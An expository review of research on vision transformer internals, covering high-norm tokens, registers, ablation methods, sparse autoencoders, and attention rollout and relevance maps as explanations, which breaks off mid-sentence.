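Baxevanakis and colleagues also repeated the three probes. In each model, they counted the 2% of tokens with the largest norms as high-norm, whether or not these tokens formed a separate group.

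| Model | Exact position, ordinary / longest | Pixel error, ordinary / longest | ImageNet class, ordinary / longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Giant | 45.5% / 7.6% | 337 / 926 | 50.0% / 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP-Base | 6.8% / 8.2% | 573 / 984 | 59.2% / 69.5% |
| DeiT-III-Medium | 7.5% / 7.1% | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2% / 79.0% |
| DINOv2-Small | 28.1% / 19.2% | 383 / 522 | 55.6% / 57.0% |
| Swin-Small | 19.4% / 13.4% | 3,945 / 3,687 | 74.1% / 76.2% |
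| PVT-b2 | 37.8% / 100% | 3,826 / 5,132 | 69.3% / 63.5% |

The longest tokens were clearly better for classification in the first three models, which have real outliers. DINOv2-Small is a useful control because its final tokens have no separate high-norm group. Its longest tokens were hardly better than the others. The position results are less convincing because, in OpenCLIP-Base and DeiT-III-Medium, even an ordinary token's exact position could be identified less than 8% of the time, so the longest tokens could not do much worse.

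The pattern did not hold for Swin and PVT, which reduce the number of patches from stage to stage. The probe's 100% score for position in PVT could occur simply because the highest-norm token was always in the same place.

Registers have become common. DINOv3 uses four, and *ViT-5* (2026) includes four by default in its updated vision transformer design. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that registers raised the ImageNet accuracy of the official DINOv2 models by 0.4 to 0.7 points at all four sizes.

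### Replacing the contents of registers

A probe can identify the class from a register, but the network may not need that information. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) tested whether it does by replacing the registers after every layer in four ways.

The first replacement was a vector of zeros, a common choice in ablation studies. The second was the register's average at that layer over 5,000 images. The third was random noise with the same mean and variance as the real register, and the fourth was the register from a different image. The last three remove the information about the current image but keep the values in a range typical for the network.

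The table shows results for DINOv3's Small model. Classification and segmentation use linear probes on the frozen network. Patch matching tests whether the features can locate the same spot in two altered versions of an image.

| Contents of the registers | Classification | Segmentation | Patch matching | Similarity of patch tokens to the originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62.0% | 78.5 | 78.9% | 1.000 |
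| Zeros | 25.4% | 47.6 | 57.8% | 0.584 |
| Average | 62.1% | 78.6 | 78.8% | 0.999 |
| Noise | 62.0% | 78.6 | 78.7% | 0.998 |
| Another image's registers | 62.0% | 78.6 | 78.6% | 0.998 |

Zeroing the registers may exaggerate their importance. It lowered classification accuracy by 36.6 points, while none of the other replacements changed any score by more than 0.3 points. In DINOv2-Small with registers, zeroing them caused an 18.9-point drop, while the other replacements stayed within about a point of the original. The Base models showed the same pattern.

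Parodi and colleagues conclude that these tasks require plausible register values but not the image's own values. They add that the replacements changed the network's internal state. That fairly describes DINOv2, where the cosine similarity fell to about 0.95, but in DINOv3 it stayed at 0.998 or higher, so the patch tokens barely depended on the registers' image-specific content.

### Why zeros mislead

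An input that carries no information about the image can still be essential because it takes attention that would otherwise go to other inputs. Suppose a patch gives a register a score of 2 and two other patches a score of 0 each. The softmax weights are 79% for the register and 11% for each patch. Setting the register's key to zero lowers its score to 0 and makes all three weights equal. The two patches together then receive 67% of the attention instead of 21%, so the update contains about three times as much of their content as it did during training. Replacing the register with an average register would keep the score near 2 and leave the weights almost unchanged.

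In a real network, layer normalisation and learned constants turn the zero vector into a different key, but that key still never occurred in training. The disturbance grows from layer to layer. In the last layer of DINOv3-Small, zeroing changed the attention patterns 177 times as much as averaging did, by one measure of the difference between distributions.

Zeroing a token does less harm when it receives little attention. In the Small models, zeroing four random patches lowers classification accuracy by at most one point. In DINOv3-Small, the class token gives 29% of its last-layer attention to the four registers. If it attended evenly to all 196 patches and four registers, four patches would get about 2%.

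*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* had reported similar results two years earlier. In CLIP's Large model, a few values in the high-norm tokens are extremely large and nearly the same for every image. Setting the two largest to zero in layer 13 reduced accuracy considerably, but setting them to their averages had little effect. In the same study, fixing all four DINOv2 registers to their averages at every layer changed ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.2 points at any model size, and accuracy stayed at 87.0% in the giant model.

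These numbers work like the bias terms in a linear layer. A network can depend on them completely even though they carry no information about the input. Other evidence suggests the registers' content is largely interchangeable. According to *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), a single constructed token can approximate what all four registers of DINOv2-Large pass on to other tokens, with a cosine similarity of 0.834.

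### Zeroing the class token

Parodi and colleagues also zeroed the class token after every layer and measured segmentation, which uses only the patch tokens. In DINOv2-Small without registers, the score fell by 37.1 points, from 70.8 to 33.7. With registers it fell by only 0.7 points, and in DINOv3 it did not fall at all. The researchers conclude that registers keep the patch tokens from depending on the class token.

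Parodi and colleagues' argument about zeros applies here too. Without registers, patches may attend to the class token for a constant contribution, and zeroing it would then do damage even if the patches needed none of its information. Repeating the segmentation test with an average class token instead of zeros would show whether patches need that information or only the constant contribution. Parodi and colleagues report that replacement only for classification, where accuracy inevitably fell, to 0.1%, because the classifier used the class token and so received the same vector for every image.

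### Where the contents do matter

Parodi and colleagues tested only Small and Base models, but registers matter more in larger models. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, restricted the class token in the last layer of DINOv2 so that it could collect information only from patches or only from registers. In the Small and Base models, the class token computed from patches alone was nearly identical to the normal one, as measured by CKA. In the giant model, registers alone gave a closer match than patches alone, and a classifier performed poorly on the patch-only class token.

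This is compatible with the giant model's unchanged accuracy when its registers are fixed, because the class token can take most of its last update from the registers without the prediction depending on their image-specific content. The share of the class token's attention that goes to registers varies greatly from image to image in this model. Even a constant register would therefore contribute more to the update for some images than for others, and this variation would count toward the CKA match. The comparison also leaves out the information already in the class token before the last layer.

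Registers differ between images, although the register with the largest norm in the giant model looks constant, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 across images. Lappe and Giese show that a few dimensions with very large values dominate this similarity, and that layer normalisation shrinks these values before attention uses the token. The remaining dimensions can still vary with the image.

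Some of that variation is in colour and sharpness. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) trained networks to rebuild images from the frozen tokens of DINOv2 and DINOv3. Adding the registers to the patch tokens reduced the average squared pixel error by about 3%. A network given only the four registers recovered some colour and texture but few objects.

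Keeping the patch tokens fixed but inserting registers from a recoloured version of the image shifted the reconstruction's colours towards that version. Average or shuffled registers also gave worse reconstructions than registers predicted from the image's own patches. The contents of registers therefore matter for a task that depends on exact colours, at least when the network is trained to use them.

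Evidence is mixed on whether registers help with classification. Baxevanakis and colleagues gave a linear classifier the registers in addition to the class token and the average patch token, and accuracy hardly changed. *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation* (2025) reports that registers add useful information to the class token when a model is given unfamiliar kinds of images.

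### Sparse autoencoders and the texture hypothesis

A probe tests for a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its own list of features from a network's internal vectors. It is a small network that encodes a vector $x$ as a long list of feature activations $f(x)$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from that list:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

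ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a charge for active features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert f(x)\rVert_1$$

A token might be three parts "fur" and one part "green". Researchers name each feature by looking at the images that activate it most. They can also set a feature to zero and rebuild the token to see what changes.

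In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained separate autoencoders on registers and high-norm tokens from layer 8 of DINOv2-Small. A vision-language model then described the nine patches that activated each feature most. Its descriptions tended to be of objects and other high-level concepts for register features, and mostly of background and texture for high-norm token features. The researchers therefore call high-norm tokens a "texture sink", meaning they carry structure and texture for the network.

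Many of the tokens that Varma and colleagues selected may have been ordinary. They took the 2.37% of patch tokens with the highest norms, the proportion that Darcet and colleagues had found in the giant model. This cutoff selects tokens even in a model with no separate high-norm group, and earlier measurements showed no such group in the output of DINOv2-Small.

The descriptions are also weak evidence because the vision-language model was given the pixels of the patches rather than the contents of the tokens. High-norm tokens occur on plain background, so their patches would show background and texture whatever the tokens contained. Darcet and colleagues identified the type of aircraft from a high-norm token in 79% of their images, which they could not have done if the token held only the texture of its own patch.

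Varma and colleagues' ablations are also inconclusive. The researchers removed five features, and the table shows how much the network's representations changed, measured as a drop in cosine similarity.

| Source of the features | Five most active removed | Five least active removed |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | 48.17% | 47.05% |
| High-norm tokens | 0.31% | 0.28% |

Varma and colleagues interpret the difference between the rows as evidence that register features are about 150 times more important. But removing the least active register features did almost as much damage as removing the most active ones, so what the removed features represent can't be the main cause of the damage. They acknowledge this and suggest that any strong disturbance of the registers causes the same general failure.

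Inserting the autoencoder's reconstruction of a register could do much of the damage before any features are removed, because the reconstructions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 to the original registers.

Varma and colleagues also replaced registers with their averages. Replacing one had almost no effect, but replacing two cut the similarity by about half. Parodi and colleagues replaced all four registers of the same model with averages, and the similarity of the patch tokens stayed at 0.96. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* also found almost no loss of accuracy from this replacement at this model size. The studies may have computed the averages differently, but two of the three indicate that the replacement is harmless.

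Ro and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on three CLIP models and reached a different conclusion about high-norm tokens. After choosing a norm cutoff for each model, they first tested whether the tokens were stable by comparing the overlap between two crops of the same image, shifted by one patch. The pixels in the overlap were identical, but the high-norm tokens often appeared in different places. Attention to them moved by 4.4 to 5.4 patches on average, compared with 1.3 to 2.5 patches for attention to other tokens. A patch therefore becomes a high-norm token partly because of its surroundings.

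Ro and colleagues then scored every feature by how far its activations moved between the two crops. Most features stayed in place. The researchers call these local and interpret the features that moved a lot as global. In CLIP's ViT-L/14, the total activation of global features averaged 172 in high-norm tokens and 3 in other tokens.

This result follows partly from the method. High-norm tokens change position between crops, so any feature that marks them will move too, even if it contains nothing about the image. Removing the local features is a better test of what the others contain. With the local features removed, a linear classifier trained on the averaged patch tokens of ViT-L/14 still reached 78.3% on ImageNet, compared with 80.8% for the original tokens. Much of the class information therefore remained outside the local features, although some of it could be in the part of the tokens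 that the autoencoder did not reconstruct.

Removing the global features instead did not lower accuracy in any of the three CLIP models, and accuracy in ViT-L/14 rose slightly to 81.3%. Nor did accuracy fall in DINOv2, DeiT-III or SigLIP 2 at any size that Ro and colleagues tested. The local features were evidently enough for classification, so even if high-norm tokens hold a summary of the image, that summary seems to duplicate information available elsewhere.

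## Why background patches come to hold information about the whole image

To fully explain high-norm tokens, we need to know both what makes their vectors long and how they get information about the rest of the image. Researchers have studied a few MLP neurons, training with image-level labels, and attention from patches to the class token as possible causes.

### A few neurons create the high norms

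In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues tracked the largest patch norm after every attention and MLP block over 1,000 ImageNet images. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, the norm jumped at the MLP block of layer 6, and the class token soon began to attend strongly to single patches. In DINOv2-Large, the norm jumped at the MLP block of layer 17, which is the eighteenth of 24 because they number layers from 0.

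In OpenCLIP's layer 6, fewer than 10 of the 3,072 neurons had consistently high activations on the patch with the highest norm. In DINOv2's layer 17, fewer than 25 neurons did. These neurons were active at the positions of all the high-norm tokens and at few others. Jiang and colleagues call them register neurons and find them automatically by averaging each neuron's activation over the high-norm positions in many images and keeping the neurons with the highest averages.

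To test whether register neurons cause the high norms, the researchers took each neuron's highest activation in an image, copied it to a patch of their choice, and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The high norm moved to the chosen patch, and so did the class token's attention. They could arrange high-norm tokens in the shape of a heart. Random neurons had no such effect, even when given the register neurons' high activations. The effect therefore depends on what the neurons write to the residual stream as well as how active they are. The register neurons they examined have large output weights in the same few dimensions of the residual stream.

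The high norm can also move to a token outside the image. Jiang and colleagues appended an extra token, initially all zeros, and copied the register neurons' activations there. This "test-time register" then had the high norm, without retraining. With DINOv2-Large on the VOC 2007 photographs, it raised the share of images in which LOST found an object from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% for a model trained with registers. Linear probes show that the new token also holds a summary of the image.

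| Token of DINOv2-Large | ImageNet accuracy of a probe |
|---|---|
| Class token | 85.6% |
| Patch at the centre | 73.3% |
| High-norm patch | 84.5% |
| Trained register | 83.1% |
| Test-time register | 84.5% |

The extra token has no pixels of its own, so everything the probe found in it must have come through attention. The register neurons explain the token's high norm, but they can explain its information only indirectly, for instance by changing what the token collects in later layers. Probing an extra token while the register neurons are inactive would show whether the high norm matters for collecting a summary, but the study doesn't include this test. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine attention layers as a possible cause.

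Setting the register neurons to zero without moving their activations lowered OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. Adding one fixed key and one fixed value to every attention head restored it to 71.3%. These vectors were averages over 1,000 images, so they carried no information specific to the image being classified. As with averaged registers, the prediction needed a constant contribution to attention. At least for classification, the class information in high-norm tokens could therefore be a by-product of their role in providing that contribution.

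A patch that receives a high norm loses its own content. CLIP often misclassifies a photograph when someone writes the name of another object on it. These attacks succeeded on 50.5% of the images in one test set. Moving the high norms onto the patches with the writing reduced this to 7.5%, about the same as painting over the writing (7.6%).

### Training with image-level labels

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) argue in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* that the cause lies in training. An image-level label doesn't specify which patches show the object. Photographs contain many background patches, and attention connects each of them to the object. They argue that the easiest way for the model to reduce the loss is therefore to spread object information into background tokens and build its summary of the image from those tokens. They call this lazy aggregation.

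To measure it, they define a patch score, the cosine similarity between a final patch token and the final class token:

$$S_i = \frac{z_i \cdot z_{\text{cls}}}{\lVert z_i\rVert\,\lVert z_{\text{cls}}\rVert}$$

For a ResNet, the average of the final features replaces the class token. The Point-in-Box score uses ImageNet validation images with a single annotated object. It is the percentage of these images in which the patch with the highest patch score lies inside the box that annotators drew around the object.

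| Training | ResNet | ViT | ViT with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 68.4 | 42.7 | 41.5 |
| DINO | 71.1 | 45.3 | |
| OpenCLIP | 53.9 | 39.8 | 37.6 |

Registers removed the high norms but did not raise the Point-in-Box score, and DINO's vision transformer scored low even though it has no high-norm tokens. A low score is therefore distinct from a high norm, though the two may have a common cause.

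The comparison favours the ResNets. Their summary is the average of the local features, so each feature contributes to it directly. In a supervised vision transformer with a class token, training does not require an object's final token to point in the same direction as the class token. The scores also lack a baseline. Choosing patches at random would score the average share of the image that the boxes cover. If that were 40%, a score of 42.7 would mean that the highest-scoring patch fell on the object only slightly more often than a random patch, which would not show a bias towards the background. However, Shi and colleagues also plotted the scores of all patches, and most of the high-scoring ones were in the background.

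As a ViT-B/16 trained, its Point-in-Box score rose only from about 42 to 44, while its accuracy improved steadily. Shi and colleagues conclude that object information spreads into the background from the start of training. High norms appear much later, after about a third of training in DINOv2's giant model.

They also masked patches of the input image. Removing up to 70% of the patches, starting with the highest-scoring, did not reduce the accuracy of a ViT-B/16 and sometimes raised it by about a point. Removing the lowest-scoring 70% cut accuracy by up to 60%. The classifier evidently needs the pixels of the low-scoring patches, which more often show the object.

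This test shows which pixels the prediction needs, but not which tokens store information. Suppose the token of a sky patch holds a complete summary of an aeroplane photograph. The summary came from the aeroplane's patches, so the sky token can still collect it after the sky is painted over. Testing whether the network uses that summary would require replacing the token's contents in a later layer. The masking result does count against one reading of lazy aggregation, in which the network recognises the object from the background's own pixels.

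### Fewer background tokens and shorter attention

Shi and colleagues tested the two proposed causes separately. To reduce the share of background tokens, they trained a ViT-Base with patches of 28 pixels instead of 16. This lowered the share by about 10% and raised the Point-in-Box score from 44 to 52, but accuracy fell from 62% to 55%. Larger patches also change the measurement, because there are 64 patches to choose from instead of 196.

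To limit how far information can spread, they replaced global attention in a ViT-Small with attention inside small windows.

| Layers with window attention | ImageNet accuracy | Point-in-Box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 50.1 |
| Four of them | 71.7% | 52.1 |
| All | 63.9% | 59.8 |

The trade-off is expected if global attention both helps classification and carries object information into the background. But even with attention restricted to windows in every layer, the highest-scoring patch lay outside the box in 40% of the images, so long-range attention is unlikely to explain all of those cases.

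A proposed remedy, LazyStrike, changes how the network forms its summary of the image during training. It discards the encoder's class token and averages patch tokens instead. For each dimension of the summary, it averages only patches whose values change little when a filter smooths each patch's vector across its dimensions. The Point-in-Box score rose from 42.7 to 55.1 in the supervised model, from 44.5 to 69.7 in DINO and from 39.8 to 50.1 in CLIP. The high norms also disappeared.

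The selection seems to matter more than the smoothing. In a CLIP-style model, averaging all the patches gave a segmentation score of 13.5 on VOC, taking the largest value in each dimension gave 71.9, and LazyStrike with half the patches gave 75.9. ImageNet accuracy was similar for LazyStrike (56.2%) and the full average (55.3%), so image-level accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. These results are the strongest evidence that the way a network forms its summary during training affects where class information ends up.

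### Object patches that decode correctly but score low

Schaffer and colleagues found that in most supervised classifiers, object patches have a higher logit for the correct class than background patches do. This can be true even though Point-in-Box scores are low, because the logit and the Point-in-Box score compare a patch token with different things.

A class logit depends on one direction in the token, while the patch score depends on the whole class token. Suppose tokens have two dimensions, the goldfinch logit is the first coordinate, and the class token is (1, 3).

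| Token | Goldfinch logit | Patch score |
|---|---|---|
| Object patch (3, 1) | 3 | 0.60 |
| Background patch (0.5, 2) | 0.5 | 0.997 |

The object patch decodes more strongly to "goldfinch", but the background patch is more similar to the class token. The second coordinate could represent the scene, or a component that is the same for every image.

The scores also summarise an image differently. Schaffer and colleagues compare the average scores of object and background patches, while Point-in-Box depends only on the highest-scoring patch. If all 50 object patches score 0.5 and the 146 background patches score 0.2 except for one at 0.9, the object has the higher average (0.5 against 0.205), but the highest-scoring patch is in the background.

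The choice of layer is less likely to explain the disagreement. Schaffer and colleagues mainly used the second-to-last layer and Shi and colleagues the last, but a ViT-B/16's decoded maps favoured the object in 93.8% of images even in the last layer. Differences in training may matter more. Shi and colleagues trained their own networks, citing DeiT for the supervised ones, and DeiT's Tiny and Small models are among the few supervised classifiers with inverted maps. Computing both scores on the same trained network would show how much of the disagreement comes from the scores.

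### Patches attend to the class token before their norms rise

Ma and colleagues propose that background patches get global information directly from the class token. They examined DINOv2-Large layer by layer as it processed 100 photographs with outlined objects. They call a background patch "rogue" if it receives more of the class token's attention in the last layer than any object patch does.

Rogue patches attended unusually strongly to the class token from about layer 13, with attention weights peaking at 0.40 in layer 15. Their norms rose sharply only around layer 17, where Jiang and colleagues had also found the jump. Around layers 18 to 20, the class token began to concentrate its attention on these patches. These changes occurred in the same order in two other models.

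| Model | Patches attend more to the class token from | Norms rise from |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Layer 13 | Layer 17 |
| DINOv2-giant | Layer 12 | Layer 17 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |

Ma and colleagues suggest a feedback loop. A patch that takes in much of the class token's vector becomes similar to it. The class token may then attend more to that patch and take back its own information.

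### How fast patches could align with the class token

To show that such attention can make patches resemble the class token, Ma and colleagues analyse a simplified network that has only attention and skip connections. Each token passes on its vector unchanged. Let $h_i$ be the vector of patch $i$, $h_C$ the class token, and $a$ the attention weights. One layer updates the patch to

$$h_i' = h_i + a_{iC}h_C + \sum_j a_{ij}h_j$$

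The weights $a_{iC}$ and $a_{ij}$ add up to 1. In the model, attention for the class token is assumed to return the token's own vector, so $h_C' = 2h_C$.

Now let $e_i = h_i - h_C$ be the gap between a patch and the class token. Replacing every $h_j$ with $h_C + e_j$ makes the class-token terms in $h_i'$ add up to $2h_C$. Subtracting $h_C'$ cancels them:

$$e_i' = e_i + \sum_j a_{ij}e_j$$

Suppose every patch gives the class token a weight of at least $\varepsilon$. The weights on the patches then add up to at most $1-\varepsilon$. If $E$ is the length of the largest gap, no new gap can be longer than $E + (1-\varepsilon)E = (2-\varepsilon)E$. The class token has meanwhile doubled in length, so the relative gap $\rho = E/\lVert h_C\rVert$ obeys

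$$\rho' \leq \frac{2-\varepsilon}{2}\,\rho = \Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big)\rho$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the relative gap shrinks by at least a fifth per layer. At most 51% of it remains after three layers, and at most 11% after ten. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, up to 60% can remain after ten layers.

The bound holds only if every patch attends to the class token this much in every layer, but in DINOv2-Large the rogue patches stand out from the rest. If only one patch has a weight of 0.4 and the others' relative gap stays at 1, the same algebra gives that patch a weaker limit, $r' \leq (r + 0.6)/2$, where $r$ is its relative gap. Starting from 1, the limit falls to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65, but never below 0.6, because the patch also keeps taking in vectors from patches that differ from the class token.

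The model also predicts that a patch's norm approaches the class token's, so it doesn't explain a sudden jump. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain which patches become rogue or why their norms grow so sharply.

Layer normalisation, which the model omits, counteracts the alignment. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, measured the cosine similarity between the class token and the patches of DINOv2-Large at each step within a layer, over 1,000 images. Attention raised the similarity markedly. The normalisation before attention reduced it to about zero, because some dimensions have large values only in the class token or only in the patches, and its learned weights rescale each dimension separately.

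### Limiting attention to the class token

The order of events doesn't prove that attention to the class token causes the high norms, so Ma and colleagues capped the weight that patches can give the class token in every layer. They distributed the excess among the other tokens in proportion to their existing weights. With a cap of 0.1, a patch that gave the class token 0.4 now gives it 0.1, and its other weights grow by half. The table shows the results for DINOv2-Large, with norms measured after the second-to-last layer.

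| Cap | Norm of rogue patches | Norm of ordinary background patches | Share of the class token's attention on rogue patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 523 | 54 | 28.6% |
| 0.3 | 354 | 53 | 24.7% |
| 0.2 | 289 | 52 | 21.6% |
| 0.1 | 173 | 50 | 13.9% |
| 0 | 124 | 49 | 11.5% |

Full blocking cut the norms of the rogue patches by 76% and the attention they receive by 60%, although the cap isn't applied to the class token's own attention weights. The norms fell steadily as the cap tightened, which is good evidence that the capped attention contributes to the high norms. The high norms don't seem to have moved elsewhere on a large scale, since the average norm of ordinary background patches fell slightly.

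But the rogue patches' vectors were still more than twice as long as the others. The researchers also selected these patches for their extreme values in the unmodified network, so many kinds of disturbance might have made them less extreme. Capping attention to some other token by the same amount would have been a useful control.

The experiment also can't separate the class token's information from its constant contribution, because blocking removes both, much as zeroing a register does.

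The size of the effect varies between models. In DINOv2-giant, full blocking reduced the norm of rogue patches from 478 to 53, almost the same as the norm of ordinary patches. In OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, it reduced the norm by only 18%, from 109 to 89.

Blocking nevertheless improved OpenCLIP's patch tokens. The model's segmentation score on VOC 2012, without training for the task, rose from 33.4 to 40.5, compared with 35.1 for a test-time register. So patch tokens can lose local information through their exchange with the class token, even where that exchange contributes little to their norms.

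A trained network's weights have adapted to the exchange, so blocking it afterwards may not undo all the damage. Ma and colleagues therefore also used 500 images to find directions that contribute strongly to the class token's value vectors, and removed those directions from the patches' value vectors. With this correction and full blocking, DINOv2-giant located an object in 65.3% of the VOC 2007 images, compared with 52.4% for the original model, 62.1% with blocking alone and 64.8% for a model trained with registers.

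### How far the explanations fit together

The findings about neurons and attention in DINOv2-Large suggest a plausible sequence. Some background patches take in much of the class token's vector in layers 13 to 15, register neurons respond to these patches and raise their norms around layer 17, and the class token then attends to the patches. If so, blocking the patches' early attention to the class token would reduce their norms by making the register neurons less active. Neither study tested this link, which would require recording the register neurons while blocking that attention.

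The early layers can't supply all the information that background patches come to hold about the image. DINOv2's class token changes direction sharply in the late layers, so what patches take from it in layer 15 is not yet the final summary. If a probe can identify the class from a high-norm patch almost as well as from the class token, that patch has probably continued to collect information after layer 15.

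Patches can evidently also acquire global information from each other, not only from the class token. In Vilas and colleagues' ViT-B/32, patch tokens decoded to the right class just as often when they could not attend to the class token. SigLIP's image encoders have no class token, as Schaffer and colleagues note. Its successor, SigLIP 2, doesn't have one either but still develops high-norm tokens.

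Lazy aggregation offers a reason why training would tolerate or even favour global information in background tokens, but it doesn't predict which layer, neurons or patches are involved. LazyStrike's success supports this explanation but doesn't rule out that patches get global information from the class token. LazyStrike discards the class token's output, so training no longer turns that token into a summary that patches could take in.

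Removing high norms doesn't fully restore the patch tokens, whichever cause is responsible. Marouani and colleagues trained DINOv2-Large with a fixed attention bias that prevents high-norm tokens. Giving the class token and the patches separate normalisation weights still raised the average segmentation score from 64.5 to 65.6, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 85.4% to 85.1%. Lappe and Giese found that in large models without registers, the class token can act as a register because its skip connection preserves what it collected in earlier layers.

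The most direct test would be to train a large self-supervised model from the start without letting patches attend to the class token. Ma and colleagues left this for future work because of the cost. CaiT already has such a design, but its developers trained it for supervised classification and did not examine it for high-norm tokens.

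## Attention maps and relevance maps as explanations of a prediction

A popular way to explain a vision transformer's prediction is to show which patches its class token attends to in the last layer. In ViT-B/16, each of that layer's 12 heads computes one attention weight from the class token to each of the 196 patches. Arranging these weights in a 14 × 14 grid and enlarging it to the size of the photograph gives a heat map, for one head or for the average of all 12. Caron and colleagues made such maps famous with DINO, whose maps often followed the outline of the main object even though it was trained without labels or outlines.

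The outlines show where DINO's class token attends. Treating them as an explanation assumes that the class token summarizes the image by averaging local patch features, weighted by attention. Lappe and Giese call this the patch integration assumption. It can fail for several reasons.

### What a last-layer map leaves out

By the last layer, the patch tokens have exchanged information many times, so a patch of sky that is bright in the map may carry information about a bird. Jiang and colleagues' test-time register, a token with no pixels of its own, holds a summary of the image.

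The map also shows weights without the vectors they multiply. *Token Transformation Matters* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) gives examples in which background patches receive large weights but pass on short vectors, while the object receives small weights and passes on long ones. The paper's method multiplies each attention weight by the factor by which the value and output matrices change the vector's length. It also gives more weight to vectors that keep their direction. The correction for length is sensible, but the one for direction is harder to justify, because the change in direction may be what changes the class score.

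Averaging attention over heads hides differences between them. If one head gives an attention weight of 0.9 to the object and 0.1 to the background, and another does the reverse, the average map is uniform.

Skip connections carry information that the class token collected in earlier layers to the output without it appearing in the last layer's attention map. In Krishna Kumar's ViT-B, a probe could identify the class from the class token almost as well before the last layer as after it, so the token already held most of the information needed for classification before the attention shown in the map.

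Finally, attention weights do not depend on the class being explained. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the last-layer attention map is the same for both classes.

Researchers on language models have argued since 2019 about whether attention explains predictions. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) reviews an influential experiment in which Jain and Wallace constructed attention weights that differed as much as possible from a model's own but left its predictions virtually unchanged. This can happen when tokens pass on similar vectors. If two patches both pass on (1, 0), swapping their weights of 0.9 and 0.1 doesn't change the output. Patch tokens become more alike in a vision transformer's later layers, so the bright and dark spots of an attention map may be partly interchangeable.

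### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a way to account for the mixing in earlier layers. Their attention rollout averages each layer's weights over the heads, which gives a matrix $A_\ell$. It then averages this matrix with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the skip connection, and multiplies the layers together:

$$\hat{A}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_\ell + I), \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat{A}_L \cdots \hat{A}_2\,\hat{A}_1$$

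Multiplying the matrices adds up all the paths from an input token to a final token, weighting each path by the product of the weights along it.

Take a network with two layers and three tokens: class, object and background. In layer 1, the background patch takes 0.8 from the object and 0.2 from itself, while the other two tokens attend only to themselves. With rows for the receiving tokens, in that order, the matrices are

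$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.8 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

In layer 2, the class token gives 0.2 to itself, 0.2 to the object and 0.6 to the background. The raw map therefore shows the background three times as bright as the object. Averaging with the identity changes the class token's row to (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), and multiplying this row by $\hat{A}_1$ gives

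$$\text{object: } 0.1 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.22, \qquad \text{background: } 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$$

The remaining 0.60 belongs to the class token's own starting vector. Rollout gives the object a higher score than the background patch because much of what the background patch passes on came from the object.

The result depends on how much weight the skip connection gets. If attention counted for a quarter of each update instead of half, the object would get 0.08 and the background 0.12, so the background would again score higher. With no skip connection, the object would get 0.68 and the background 0.12. Rollout gives the skip connection a weight of one half for every token in every layer, but Raghu and colleagues found that its relative size varies with depth and differs between the class token and the patches.

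Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small language model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They measured each word's importance by replacing it with an unknown-word symbol and recording how much the probability of the right answer changed. In the first layer, the raw attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.69 with this measure. The correlation was close to zero in the middle layers and 0.29 in the last, as one would expect if mixing were the problem. Rollout through all six layers had a correlation of 0.71.

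Rollout helped much less in a larger model that judges the sentiment of sentences, where its correlation with a gradient-based measure of importance was 0.13, compared with 0.09 for raw attention. Abnar and Zuidema warn that the method makes many simplifying assumptions. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention would spread information, not of how the hidden vectors change.

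Attention rollout accounts for the mixing of information between patches in earlier layers, but it leaves out the value vectors, the MLP blocks and the differences between heads. It also gives the same map for every class. Because its weights are never negative, evidence for and against a class adds up instead of cancelling.

### Weighting attention by its effect on a class

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, kept the multiplication over layers but changed what goes into each matrix:

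$$\bar{A}_\ell = I + \text{mean over heads of } \big(\nabla A_\ell \odot R_\ell\big)^+, \qquad C = \bar{A}_L \cdots \bar{A}_2\,\bar{A}_1$$

Here $\nabla A_\ell$ contains the gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to each attention weight, which is positive where a slightly larger weight would raise the score. $R_\ell$ contains the relevance of each weight, calculated by a separate backward pass. The plus sign replaces negative products with zero. The class token's row of $C$ is used as the explanation.

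A simpler version followed in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, by Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), which uses the attention weights $A_\ell$ themselves in place of $R_\ell$. A little algebra shows what the gradient adds. If $y$ is the class score, then for each head

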